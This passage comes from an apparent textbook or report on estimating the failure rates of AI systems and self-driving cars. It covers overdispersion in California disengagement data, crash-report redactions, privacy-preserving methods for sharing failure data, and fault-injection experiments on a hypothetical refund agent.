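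| Simulated perception errors | Timed errors in three parts of a self-driving car's perception system | Do errors in one part cause errors in another? |
| California disengagements, 2017–2019 | Dates for each test car, with monthly mileage | Does the rate per mile change over time? |
| California collisions, same two years | Dates for each company, with monthly mileage | How often does each company's fleet crash per mile? |

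Of the 72 reported incidents, 29 (40%) involved death or injury. The share among all AI failures is probably much lower. Zheng and colleagues warn that the incident data can't give a probability of failure, because both E and p are unknown.

Exposure is known exactly in the laboratory and simulation datasets, but the experimenters chose the inputs. The image classifier, for example, was tested on 10,000 images that the researchers had altered to fool it, so its error rate doesn't apply to ordinary photographs.

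Only the two California datasets include exposure from real use. DR-AIR does not cover language-model agents, and Pan and colleagues know of no public log of such agents in the field that records how much work they did.

### Four companies on California's roads

A **disengagement** is a switch out of self-driving mode, which either the system or a human test driver can trigger. California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and every disengagement. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements at four companies from December 2017 to November 2019.

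Their model for company m in month t is

Nₘₜ ~ Poisson(xₘₜ exp(αₘ + βₘt)),

where Nₘₜ is the number of disengagements and xₘₜ is the number of miles. Doubling the miles doubles the expected count. The parameter αₘ sets the company's starting rate per mile, and the slope βₘ says how that rate changes. Each month multiplies it by exp(βₘ), so a negative slope means fewer disengagements per mile as time passes.

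| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Slope β | Dispersion φ | Corrected standard error | Monthly change in rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | −4% to +5% |

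Waymo looks worst and Pony AI best by raw count, but Waymo has the lowest rate per mile, and Zoox's is seven times as high. The ranking changes because Waymo drove about 2.7 million miles, while Zoox drove about 98,000. Even the per-mile ranking is doubtful, since the companies drove different routes and trained their drivers differently. The California Department of Motor Vehicles warns against such comparisons in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

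Waymo's slope of −0.021 means its rate fell by about 2% a month, which would be a 40% fall over two years. The ordinary Poisson model gives this slope a standard error of 0.011, so the estimate is 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. A company that wanted to report progress might well call that an improvement.

### Why Waymo's improvement disappears

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. Real failures often cluster, so their counts vary more than that, which statisticians call **overdispersion**. Suppose the refund agent makes 60 wrong payments in six months, or 10 a month on average. If failures are independent, the monthly counts might be 7, 13, 10, 14, 6 and 10. If the lookup tool broke down twice, they might be 5, 6, 20, 7, 16 and 6.

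The usual measure is the Pearson dispersion,

φ = (1/d) Σ (y − μ)²/μ,

where y is the count in a month, μ is the count the model expects, and d is the number of months minus the number of parameters the model estimates. It should be close to 1 for Poisson data. With μ = 10 and d = 5, the steady months give exactly 1.0 and the months with breakdowns give 4.0.

A breakdown that causes ten wrong payments is one random event, but the Poisson model treats it as ten independent ones. This makes the standard errors too small. The simplest correction multiplies them by √φ, which doubles them for the retailer with the unreliable lookup tool.

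Waymo's φ is 2.03, so the standard error of its slope grows from 0.011 to 0.011 × √2.03 ≈ 0.016. The slope is now only 1.3 standard errors below zero, and a slope at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in five. Pony AI's counts are even more clustered, but its slope is steep enough to remain distinguishable from zero after the correction. Cruise's standard error hardly needed correcting. Zoox had driven too little for its flat slope to rule out a change in either direction.

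Waymo may still have improved, since the interval includes a fall of 5% a month, which would be excellent. Pan and colleagues recommend that a company in this position keep monitoring and not announce progress.

Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the same data that concluded Waymo was improving. It modelled each car separately and let the disengagement rate follow a curve, so it may have picked up changes that a straight line through monthly totals misses. But it used a Poisson process, which treats disengagements as independent after accounting for time and mileage. If disengagements clustered, the analysis would have made the trend look more certain than it was.

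The correction also doesn't explain the clusters. Pan and colleagues suggest that changes in the fleet or the routes could have caused them, and mention other models that might handle the extra variation better. If a company moved its cars from downtown to quiet suburbs halfway through, its failure rate would fall even if the software hadn't improved.

The figures from 2017 to 2019 are useful for practicing the method, but we can learn very little from them about any car now on the road. Cruise lost its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023, and its robotaxi service has since closed. Pony AI has moved its operations to China, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing.

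### What a disengagement leaves out

A disengagement count gives the same weight to precautionary takeovers and system failures. A test driver might take over because a cyclist ahead looks unsteady, even though the car might have coped. In October 2021, a rounding error shut down the self-driving system of a Pony AI test car, and within seconds the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign.

The old rule, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered cases where the technology failed or where safe operation required the driver to take over. Each company had to judge whether safety had required a takeover. Dangerous behaviour that the driver didn't notice, or noticed too late, was never counted.

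A company's reported disengagement rate can fall while the number of dangerous situations that nobody catches rises. Suppose a company's cars get into one dangerous situation per 100,000 miles, and their drivers take over in 90% of them. The drivers also take over 9.1 times per 100,000 miles as a precaution, so the company reports 10 disengagements per 100,000 miles. It then tells its drivers to be less nervous. Precautionary takeovers fall to 4.2, but the drivers now catch only 80% of the dangerous situations. The company reports 5 disengagements per 100,000 miles, half as many as before, while the number of dangerous situations that nobody catches has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2.

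The steep declines at Cruise and Pony AI could be partly due to calmer drivers. We can't rule this out, because the data don't include what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over.

### What California collects now

California stopped asking companies for disengagement reports when the DMV's new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. They also never covered cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Companies with testing permits drove just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

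The new reports cover several kinds of event, and they cover mileage for deployed cars too.

| Report | What counts | During testing | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Crashes that fall under the federal reporting order | Within days for serious crashes, otherwise monthly | Same |
| System failures | A human takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | Quarterly, for cars that rely on a human as backup |
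| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to drive or retrieve it | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Braking above 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by 3 m/s or more, where the limit is at least 35 mph | Monthly | Not required |
| Mileage | Miles in self-driving mode | Monthly | Quarterly |

According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The DMV's rules also require companies to file a report when nothing happened. Without this requirement, an analyst could mistake a missing report for a month without failures.

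Immobilisations are an example of how a change in p affects a count. Until this year, the DMV learned of them only from social media and news stories. San Francisco officials said in 2023 that the stops they knew about were probably a fraction of the total, since most of the reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice. Now that companies must report every stop, the recorded number will probably jump, even if the cars stop less often.

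These stops also come in clusters. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped on the roads. Counting each stopped car as an independent failure would repeat the overdispersion mistake. The new form records whether several cars from one company blocked a lane within 50 metres of each other, which catches some clusters but would miss cars stranded across a whole city.

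System failures are a better measure than disengagements, but they still depend on a human taking over and on the company deciding whether a malfunction was the cause. A driverless car that enters a construction zone by mistake and drives out might not appear in any of these event reports. A police officer who saw it could issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the DMV within 72 hours.

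### What a failure log should contain

The retailer can design a better log than California's. Pan and colleagues want each failure linked to the circumstances in which it happened and to the repair that followed. Six fields would be enough to start with for the refund agent.

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Paid the wrong Maria Lopez at 14:05 on 3 March | Nobody can check whether this meets the definition of a failure |
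| Severity | $80, recovered after two days | An $80 mistake counts the same as an $80,000 one |
| Exposure | 219,000 refunds that day | The retailer has a count and no rate |
| Version | Agent 4.2, lookup tool 1.9 | Good results from old versions hide a bad new one |
| Conditions | Two customers with the same name | The estimate fails when the mix of customers changes |
| Corrective action | Lookup by customer number from 6 March | Nobody can test whether the repair worked |

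A failure rate doesn't measure severity, which matters because a few failures can account for most of the damage. If 79 wrong payments are for $80 and one is for $80,000, the average loss is about $1,080, and the large error makes up 93% of the total.

Companies tend to make repairs after a bad month. A bad month is often partly bad luck, so the next one is likely to look better even if the repair did nothing. To judge whether a repair worked, the retailer should compare the new failure rate with the rate over a long period before the repair, not just with the rate in the month that prompted it.

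For system failures during testing, California's rules require the date, time, location and cause, but not the software version, the repair or the vehicle's identification number. An analyst who has only the required fields can calculate a company's failure rate but can't tell whether one car or one software update caused most of the failures.

For an AI agent, Pan and colleagues would also log the tools it used, the information it retrieved, the permissions it had and any human intervention. The retailer needs that detail mainly for refunds that went wrong, but it needs exposure data for all refunds. If six of ten wrong payments involved two customers with the same name, the retailer can't calculate the risk of a wrong payment when customers share a name until it knows how many successful refunds also involved a shared name. A daily count of refunds for each software version, split by whether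 the customer shares a name with someone else, would be enough and wouldn't need to include customers' names.

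## Using failure records under privacy and confidentiality limits

The refund agent's log has six fields: event, severity, exposure, version, conditions and corrective action. The retailer can use all of them. An insurer, a university researcher or another retailer with the same agent would probably see none, because the retailer's lawyers have several reasons to refuse access. Each reason applies to different fields.

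### Five reasons to withhold a log

| Reason | What goes missing from the refund log | What an outsider can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The event and its conditions, such as the customer's message and order history | Check that the event was a failure, or link failures to conditions such as shared names |
| Contracts that forbid retention | The event's tool calls, deleted before anyone complains | Find the cause of a failure that someone noticed late |
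| Trade secrets | Version and exposure | Compare versions, or calculate any rate |
| Security | The exact conditions that trigger a failure, and the repair | Reproduce the failure, or test the repair |
| Fear of lawsuits | Severity, corrective action and sometimes the whole entry | Weigh failures by cost, or trust the count |

Failure records can contain personal data. A refund request may include bank details and the reason someone returned a medical device, video from a self-driving car shows passers-by, and an agent's log contains copies of whatever the agent opened. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It allows longer storage for statistical research, with safeguards, and does not cover truly anonymous information. A yearly total of 80 wrong payments in 80 million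 refunds is close to anonymous, so the law mainly restricts the detailed records behind the total.

Contracts can restrict data retention more than the law does. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some business customers "zero data retention", under which the AI company generally doesn't store prompts or answers after replying. If someone complains about an answer six weeks later, the company usually has no record of the exchange to examine. It probably still knows how many requests it handled, because it billed for them.

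Security restrictions can be temporary because the retailer can describe a weakness after repairing it. Fear of lawsuits does more lasting damage. If it stops employees from writing entries, a smaller share of failures reaches the log, and nobody can tell from the log how much smaller.

### Tesla's redacted crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the reports that companies file under its crash order. The version now in force, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions it is meant to handle), and the narrative of the crash. According to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the NHTSA web page that hosts the data, the agency also withholds the day of the crash and the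 last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. Companies don't have to report mileage.

Without the version, an analyst can't tell whether a new release crashes more often than the old one. Without the operational design domain, they can't distinguish crashes under approved conditions from crashes where the system should never have been on. They also need the day to measure the gaps between crashes, which would show whether crashes cluster. Shortening the identification number loses little information, because NHTSA gives each vehicle a substitute label that shows when the same car has crashed twice.

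The narrative is probably the worst part of a report to lose. Tesla redacted it in every robotaxi crash report for most of a year, then released all 17 narratives in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* lists them. In eight, another vehicle or rider hit the Tesla. In five, the automated system drove into something: a chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. In two more, a remote human operator had taken over and drove into a metal fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other. Of the last two, one involved a dog and the other a punctured tyre.

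An analyst would therefore count five failures for the software alone, or seven for a system that includes its remote operators. With the narratives redacted, the analyst has only the 17 crashes and details such as speed and the object struck. Six of the Teslas were at 0 mph, so they can't have driven into anything. But the remote operators' two crashes, at 8 and 9 mph into fixed objects, would look like software errors.

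Tesla still redacts the crash narratives for its driver-assistance systems, which require a human to watch the road. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, puts the redaction rate at 99.9%, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost nothing. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. That share doesn't show that its systems are worse. Electrek believes they cover more miles than any rival's, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit data may report crashes that another manufacturer would not learn of.

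These redactions removed the fields most useful for estimating reliability but left enough information to identify people who died. Electrek's reporters identified nine fatal crashes by matching the remaining fields, such as town, month, car model, speed and time of day, to local news stories. For one crash, the federal record gave a speed of 104 mph, which no public account had mentioned.

Tesla's objection is mainly commercial. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reports the company's argument that competitors could use the data to judge each version and perhaps count the crashes linked to it. A reliability analyst would want to do the same. In April 2026, a federal judge accepted most of Tesla's argument in a case brought by the Washington Post. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety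 Records* (2026), the judge found that releasing versions and narratives would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown the same for the operational design domain.

Companies sometimes combine privacy and commercial arguments. In a confidentiality request for another submission to NHTSA, Tesla noted that full vehicle identification numbers could identify people and gave this as a further reason to protect the entire submission. Deleting six digits from each number would solve that problem without hiding anything else.

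The confidentiality rules are unlikely to loosen soon. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that companies can redact critical details. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), NHTSA left its crash-reporting order unchanged. The agency said federal law forbids it to release confidential data even to state governments. It also declined to collect fleet mileage, because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. NHTSA does plan to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to object.

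### What operators can share instead

Suppose ten retailers use the same refund agent, and retailer i has rᵢ wrong payments in Tᵢ task-hours. If the failure rate is constant and the same everywhere, the best estimate is total failures divided by total hours, Σrᵢ/ΣTᵢ. Raw logs wouldn't improve this estimate, so each retailer can share just its two numbers and keep its customers' messages private. An analyst can also use the separate pairs to check whether the retailers have a common rate. If nine retailers each have 3 failures in 100,000 hours and the tenth has 20, the analyst should find out what is different about the tenth before pooling the data.

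Retailers can study versions and conditions in the same way by splitting their totals. Splitting by two versions of the agent and by whether a customer name is shared gives each retailer four groups and eight numbers, two for each group. Splitting becomes awkward for a condition such as refund size, which can take thousands of values.

**Federated estimation** handles such cases by running the calculation where the data are held. A coordinator sends each retailer trial coefficients for a model of the failure rate. Each retailer uses its own log to calculate how its likelihood would change if each coefficient rose slightly, and returns only those slopes. The coordinator adds them up, adjusts the coefficients and repeats until the summed slopes are zero. For the Poisson models of the last section, this gives the same result as pooling the logs. The slopes can still leak information, especially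 from a retailer with a single failure.

Some models can't be split into a separate term for each record. *Survival analysis*, the statistics of times to an event, often compares each unit that fails with all the units still running at that moment. *Optimal Cox regression under federated differential privacy* (2025) points out that changing one person's record can therefore affect many terms in the estimate.

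A model of how errors spread needs the time of every error in every component. If the lookup tool made 40 errors in March and the payment step made 12, the totals don't show whether the payment errors came seconds after the lookup errors or on other days. In a Hawkes process, each event briefly raises the rate of further events. *Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process* (2025) deals with the related problem of fitting such a process from only the number of events in each interval, when the likelihood has no usable formula. Simulation-based methods can work without one, but they can't recover the order of two errors counted in the same month.

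The refund agent's lookup tool, language model and payment system may belong to three different companies. Each company would have to share event times, measured on clocks that agree to within about a second. The retailer may be the only party that can collect these times.

### Adding noise to a count

Even a total can reveal who was affected by a failure. If the retailer reports three wrong payments in a small town, and a neighbour knows about two of them and suspects that another involved Maria Lopez, the total confirms the suspicion.

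**Differential privacy** limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 1, including Maria's record can make a given result at most 2.7 times as likely. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance that her record was included could raise that estimate to at most 73% after seeing the result. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

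The usual method for a count is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and is symmetric. Its standard deviation is √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the count. If each person has at most one failure and ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, which is 47% of a count of 3 but only 0.5% of a count of 300. If one customer could suffer five wrong payments, the noise would have to be five times as large, so the retailer might count only each customer's first wrong payment.

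Splitting a count into smaller ones makes the noise larger relative to each count. If the retailer publishes its 80 wrong payments as a yearly total, the noise is about 2% of the figure, but if it publishes them by month, each count is around 7 and the noise is 21% of it. Publishing the same total repeatedly with fresh noise weakens privacy, because readers can average out the noise. Each release therefore adds its ε to the total privacy loss.

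Noise also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If μ is the expected number of failures, the probability that the noisy count comes out at zero or below is

½ exp(−μ(1 − 1/e)).

Setting this to 5% gives μ = 3.64, compared with 3.0 for the exact count. A retailer whose noisy count is zero therefore needs about 364,000 hours, up from 300,000, to claim no more than one wrong payment per 100,000 hours. If the noise turns a true zero into a published 1, the same claim takes about 513,000 hours. The noise raises a true zero to 1 or more about 18% of the time.

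### Ten operators with three failures each

The size of the error also depends on who adds the noise. Suppose each of the ten retailers has three wrong payments in 3 million refunds, and ε is again 1.

| Where the noise goes in | Standard deviation of the total | Compared with the 30 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once, into the combined total | 1.4 | 5% |
| Into each retailer's count | 4.5 | 15% |
| Into each refund's record | About 5,300 | 175 times as large |

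The middle row is √10 × 1.4, because the ten errors partly cancel. In the last row, each record has a 27% chance of being switched between "paid correctly" and "paid wrongly" before the retailer receives it. This creates about 8 million false failures. An analyst can subtract the expected number, but the remaining random variation is far larger than 30. Adding noise this way means customers don't have to trust the retailer, but it makes the data useless for estimating rare failures.

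To add noise only once, the retailers need to total their counts without showing them to each other. **Secure aggregation** does this with random numbers that cancel. Suppose retailers A and B have 3 failures each and agree on a secret random number, 571. A adds it to its count and sends 574, and B subtracts it and sends −568. Neither message reveals a count, but the two add up to 6. With ten retailers, every pair agrees on its own secret number.

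The retailers still have to add noise to the result, because otherwise nine of them could pool their counts and subtract them from the total to find the tenth's. Veeraragavan and Nygård make a similar point about medical data in *Federated Survival Analysis with Node-Level Differential Privacy* (2025), noting that secure computation hides what each hospital contributes but does not protect the final survival curve.

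Chance variation in the number of failures is larger here than the added noise. If failures are independent and average 30 a year, the yearly count has a standard deviation of about 5.5. Adding noise once to the ten retailers' combined count raises this to 5.7, while adding it separately to each retailer's count raises it to 7.1. An analyst estimating the underlying failure rate therefore loses very little precision if the retailers cooperate.

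Adding this much noise protects customers but does little to protect trade secrets, because a retailer with 300 failures would still reveal its failure rate almost exactly. Hiding whether a whole company took part requires noise scaled to the largest number of failures a company might have. If that number is ten, the standard deviation of the noise rises to 14, nearly half of the 30 failures. Companies that want to hide their own rates are better off with secure aggregation, if they are willing to publish a rate for the group.

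### Private survival analysis and rare failures

Researchers who study how to keep event times private mostly use medical data, which is usually summarized with a Kaplan–Meier curve. The curve estimates the share of patients, or of machines, that have not yet had the event at each time. For the five copies of the refund agent in the first section, it drops to 80% at 200 hours and to 60% at 700. Anyone who knows that five copies started can read both failure times off the graph. *De-biased Distribution Estimation for Locally Differential Private Survival Data* (2026) warns that published curves can expose patients in the same way, especially when they are published with the number of patients still at risk.

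Fukuyama, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Utility of Privacy-Preserving Cox Regression Under Data-Driven Clipping Bounds*, measured how noise affects the Cox model, the standard way to estimate how factors such as age change the rate of an event. They used five clinical datasets with between 168 and 6,524 patients and ran 1,000 simulations at each privacy level, ε. When they added noise to patients' characteristics at ε = 1, about 90% of the statistically significant effects lost significance, even in the largest dataset. Part of the reason is that ε is divided among the variables, so with seven variables, each gets a seventh of ε and needs seven times the noise.

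Adding noise to the event times as well made the predictions even worse, because it changed the order in which patients had the event. Adding noise once, to the fitted coefficients, worked much better and came close to the original predictions at ε = 5 and above. But Fukuyama and colleagues used the data themselves to set the amount of noise, which breaks the formal privacy guarantee. Restoring the guarantee would require more noise, so their results are optimistic.

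They conclude that adding noise to the inputs requires an ε of at least 10 for useful predictions, and of 30 to 60 to preserve significance. These values give weak protection. At ε = 10, the guarantee allows a published result to shift the odds by a factor of 22,000, enough to raise a suspicion from 1% to over 99%.

The event was common in all of their datasets, affecting between 30% and 72% of patients, whereas the agent gets one refund in a million wrong. Their largest dataset has 1,962 events, while the retailer has 80 wrong payments a year. Most of the information about what causes failures comes from the failures themselves, so the retailer should expect worse accuracy than theirs, despite its 80 million records.

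Veeraragavan and Nygård's results are more encouraging but harder to rely on. They divided 228 lung-cancer patients among three simulated hospitals. Each hospital added noise to its own survival curve, and a coordinator combined the curves. They report useful results at ε = 0.5 and above. But they set the noise as if one patient could change the curve at only one of its 92 time points, and by only 1/92. With 76 patients per hospital, removing one early death shifts the curve by about 1/76 at nearly every later point. The noise therefore looks much too small for the privacy they claim, and a properly protected curve would be less accurate. The results also don't show how well the method works for rare events, since most of the patients died during the study.

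For rare failures, the evidence supports using simple totals rather than private event-time models. The ten retailers can estimate a common failure rate with 5% noise, but a private model fitted to their 30 failures would probably not identify what makes failures more likely.

### Synthetic records

A retailer could also publish **synthetic records**, invented refunds that a statistical model generates to resemble the real ones. Veeraragavan and Nygård use this approach to combine data from different hospitals. The coordinator generates artificial patients from each noisy curve and analyses them together. If the model is differentially private, the records it generates are too, and analysts can study them with ordinary software.

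Synthetic records contain no more information about failures than the model that produced them. At one wrong payment per million, a file of a million synthetic refunds will have no failures about 37% of the time. A billion records would have about a thousand failures, but these would still reflect the 80 real failures. An analyst who treated them as a thousand observations would get a margin of error about three and a half times too small.

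The model may also leave out the pattern an analyst is looking for. If it generates each refund independently, its output will lack the bad week after the database merger and the kind of overdispersion that undid Waymo's apparent improvement. Synthetic records are fine for testing analysis software before someone runs it on the real log, but they are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate.

### Confidential channels

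Another option is to give the real records to a third party that both sides trust, as in NASA's voluntary reporting scheme for aviation. NASA has no power to punish the pilots who report to it, and it removes identifying details before sharing their reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days.

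Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that few reporting systems succeed at both learning from failures and holding someone accountable for them, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

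Wei and Heim also distinguish confidential reports, where the recipient knows who wrote them, from anonymous ones. Confidential reports are better for estimating a rate because the recipient can ask follow-up questions and recognise when two people have reported the same event. Analysts need those overlaps to estimate how many events nobody reported. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported. No comparable figure exists for AI failures.

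MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, has a site where companies can report AI incidents in confidence. According to the Anti-Corruption Report, the site covers malicious acts such as model tampering and voice cloning, so a lookup tool that confuses two customers wouldn't belong there. An intermediary for reliability data would also need records of exposure (how much each tool was used). It could hold each retailer's log, match duplicates, run the analysis and add noise once to the results. The retailers' lawyers would want to know whether a court could order the intermediary to hand over the logs.

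AI companies face a version of this problem with their own data, since they can't have employees read millions of private chats. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation without identifying details. It then groups similar summaries and drops groups that come from too few users. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It does not offer the mathematical privacy guarantee that differential privacy does.

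Clio's output is close to an operational profile. A provider could learn from it that 3% of refund conversations mention changed bank details, for example, and choose its tests accordingly. The output is much less useful for counting failures, because the minimum group size removes the rarest problems and many failures don't appear in the conversation. A chat in which the agent confirms a refund reads the same whether the money went to the right customer or to another with the same name.

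## Choosing faults and running an injection experiment

The retailer has only 80 wrong payments a year to learn from, and it can't get access to most other companies' logs. Error injection lets it cause as many bad lookups as it wants in a copy of the system that moves no real money.

The standard scheme for injection experiments comes from Arlat and colleagues (1990), whose test systems included a railway signalling computer. They described an experiment by its faults, its activations (the workload run on the system during the test), its readouts (what the experimenters record) and the measures calculated from those readouts. The workload is easy to overlook, but a fault in the lookup tool has no effect if no test customer's request leads the agent to use that tool.

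### An experiment on the refund agent

The retailer starts by defining failure. Suppose it counts money sent to the wrong account as a failure and a case the agent hands to a human as a success.

The next step is to write a **fault model**, which specifies what to inject, where, when, how often and for how long. Here, the lookup tool returns the record of another customer with the same name, once, on the agent's first lookup in each case. Because the fault lasts for only one call, an agent that repeats the lookup gets the right record and can spot the difference. If the fault lasted for the whole case, both lookups would return the same wrong record. Engineers call the first kind of fault transient and the second permanent, and they call a fault that comes and goes intermittent. How the error is delivered also matters, and *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) examines how it changes an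 agent's behaviour.

Next, the retailer does a reference run of its test cases, with no fault injected, to measure how often the agent fails anyway. If 4% of a difficult set of cases go wrong without the fault and 10% with it, the fault accounts for about six percentage points, and attributing all ten to it would overstate its effect by two thirds. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the same case can end differently on two runs, so several reference runs per case are better than one. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of garbled communication between agents, also compares matched runs.

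In the injection runs, a program between the agent and its tools replaces the true record with the namesake's. The replacement should appear in the same log as the run's other events. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks a delayed message in its ordinary log entry, so an analyst can compare a faulty run with a normal one step by step.

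The retailer now has to confirm that each fault took effect. Suppose it prepares 500 cases. In 150 of them, the agent never calls the lookup tool because the customer supplied a payment reference. In another 50, the agent uses a saved copy of the right record. That leaves 300 cases in which the agent receives the wrong record.

| Outcome | Cases | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never received the wrong record | 200 | Leave out |
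| It noticed the mistake and paid the right person | 228 | Success |
| It handed the case to a human | 72 | Success |
| It paid the wrong person | 0 | Failure |

The retailer must keep the 228 corrected cases in its results because they are its evidence that the agent copes with faults. *LCFI* (2020), which describes a tool for injecting compression errors into scientific programs, gives an example of a fault that entered one loop of a program and had vanished by the next, leaving the output unaffected. Whether the 72 cases passed to a human count as failures depends on how the retailer defines failure. If they do, the same experiment gives a failure probability of 24%.

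### What 300 clean results establish

If the 300 cases are independent, the retailer can use the 3/n rule to claim with 95% confidence that the conditional failure probability for this fault is below about 1%, meaning the agent catches at least about 99% of these mistakes.

If the retailer had counted all 500 cases, it would have claimed a limit of 0.6%, even though 200 of those cases tested nothing. If a pilot run shows that only 60% of injections take effect, the retailer should plan 500 injections to get 300 useful ones.

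Failures raise the upper limit on the error rate. With 3 wrong payments in 300, the best estimate is 1% but the upper limit is about 2.6%. After repairing whatever caused the three errors, the retailer needs to test on new cases rather than rerun the same 300, because the repair was aimed at those cases.

The retailer also shouldn't keep repairing the agent and testing it on new batches until one comes out clean. An agent with a true failure probability of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. If the retailer makes ten useless repairs and tests each one on a new batch of 300 cases, the chance that at least one batch comes out clean is about 40%.

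Independence is hard to achieve with a small test set. Suppose the 300 results come from 30 customers with ten runs each, and two runs for the same customer have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides 300 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, which gives the equivalent of about 55 independent cases and raises the limit to about 5.5%. A retailer that sees no failures can't estimate that correlation from its results, so testing 300 different customers once each is safer.

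### Where in the system to inject

The same experiment can start much closer to the hardware or much closer to the final decision.

| Level | What the experimenter changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory | Flips a bit, or holds it at 0 or 1 | Simulation is slow, and many flips have no effect |
| Model weights (the numbers learned in training) | Corrupts one or more weights | The effect depends heavily on which bit changes |
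| Sensor data | Adds noise to an image or drops frames | It needs real recordings or a realistic sensor simulation |
| Detected objects | Hides a pedestrian, invents one or moves one | Someone must decide which mistakes are plausible |
| Tool and model replies | Blocks, delays, shortens or falsifies a reply | Fake errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

*CHAOS* (2026) injects faults at the lowest level, inside gem5, a simulator of computer hardware. The user chooses a register, which bits to change, and when to change them, either at given clock cycles or at a point in the program. Faults can be transient (a flipped bit) or permanent (a bit stuck at 0 or 1).

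The result of an injection experiment can depend on which bits are flipped. Suppose a neural network stores the weight 0.5 as an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number. Flipping the lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which is too small to notice. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which will probably ruin the network's output. An experimenter who picks bits at random will therefore find most flips harmless, while one who picks only exponent bits will find the network fragile. The share of flips that cause failures means little unless readers know how the bits were chosen.

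Injecting errors at a higher level avoids most of the harmless cases, because the decision-making software must deal with each injected error. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, injecting the symptoms of perception errors regardless of their causes: delayed perception, objects drifting in position or angle, phantom objects, missed objects and blind regions. In more than 18,350 simulations, self-driving cars crossed a street with traffic and no signals while one of these errors was present. Delay and drift significantly increased the risk of collision.

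This lets researchers test a car against an error before anyone knows which component could cause it, but it also means the experiment can't show how often a loose camera produces drift. The ranking of errors comes from a single kind of crossing, so it may not hold elsewhere. A phantom object may do little harm to a car waiting at a junction but much more to one that brakes for it on a motorway.

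### Hand-written errors and fitted errors

The experimenter still has to decide how large the drift should be and how long a pedestrian goes undetected, either choosing these values by hand or fitting them to recordings of a real system's mistakes.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, did both. Their earlier work used hand-made errors, and in this paper they fitted the errors to data. A **perception error model** stands in for a car's sensors and the software that interprets them. If W is the true set of surrounding objects, the model produces

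W̃ = W + E,

where E is the error and W̃ is what the car perceives. The driving software then responds to W̃. The simulator already knows W, because it created the street, so it can add the errors directly and never has to generate realistic camera images.

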